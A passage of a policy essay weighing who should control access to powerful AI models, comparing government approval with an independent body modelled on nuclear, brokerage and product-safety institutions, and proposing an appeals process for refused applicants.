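Government approval has the opposite weakness. Officials know which hospitals and power stations matter most and may know which applicants are fronts for foreign spies, but in June they limited one model to about 20 customers and allowed no customers to use another. They are better placed to veto a few dangerous applicants than to approve every harmless one.

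An independent body is the most ambitious option. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* proposes turning Anthropic's project into one, and draws on earlier cases. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, every American nuclear utility joined an industry institute that inspects power plants, because a meltdown at one would have turned the public against all of them. FINRA, a non-governmental body overseen by a federal regulator, supervises American stockbrokers. Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical goods, cannot ban a product, but building codes, insurers and shops made its approval nearly compulsory.

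The essay derives four conditions for success from such cases. The assessors have to be independent experts, staying out has to carry a serious disadvantage, nearly everyone has to take part, and a regulator, insurer or court has to back the body's judgements. Glasswing met none of these conditions fully in April. Anthropic ran it, OpenAI was not part of it, and it could not stop anyone from releasing a model.

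The essay suggests two ways to fix this without waiting for Congress. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could refuse to host models from developers that don't take part. The Federal Trade Commission can also already treat it as deception if a developer publicly promises to follow the body's rules and then breaks them. The online advertising industry has a scheme of this kind, which has taken more than 120 compliance actions.

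The first suggestion is the most dangerous because three companies that sell their own AI models would control whether a rival could reach customers. The essay warns that a badly designed body could become a cartel. A boycott by American cloud companies also would not stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model. AI companies will remember that the American nuclear industry stagnated for decades under its institute, although its plants became safer and the institute may not have caused the stagnation.

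Sacks has a different complaint. In August he attacked a proposed AI version of FINRA as a "DMV for AI" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026), referring to the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. He expected every new model to be held in a queue for testing while China moved ahead, and he thought the body would be a government regulator in disguise.

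The queue is a real danger if a body must approve models before release, but much less of one if the body only hears complaints about who gets access. The developer could release its model to the first group on its own judgement and the body would review refusals afterwards, so nobody who already had access would have to wait.

Such an appeal could start small. A refused applicant would receive a written reason, and a few outside experts, paid by several developers but with no stake in any of them, would decide the appeal within two weeks. The applicant would not have access in the meantime, so filing an appeal would not be enough to give a dangerous applicant access. The experts could also publish how often each developer refused small firms and foreign ones, which would be the first real evidence on whether developers favour some applicants over others. Anthropic and OpenAI already have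 written criteria, so they would mainly need to add the outside experts.

The government would still need the power to act overnight in an emergency, because only a government can weigh secret intelligence. The law could require it to give its reasons to a judge, in private if necessary, and any order suspending access could lapse after two weeks unless the judge extended it. In June, such a rule might have restored users' access to Fable 5 only a few days sooner, but somebody outside the administration would have seen the evidence.
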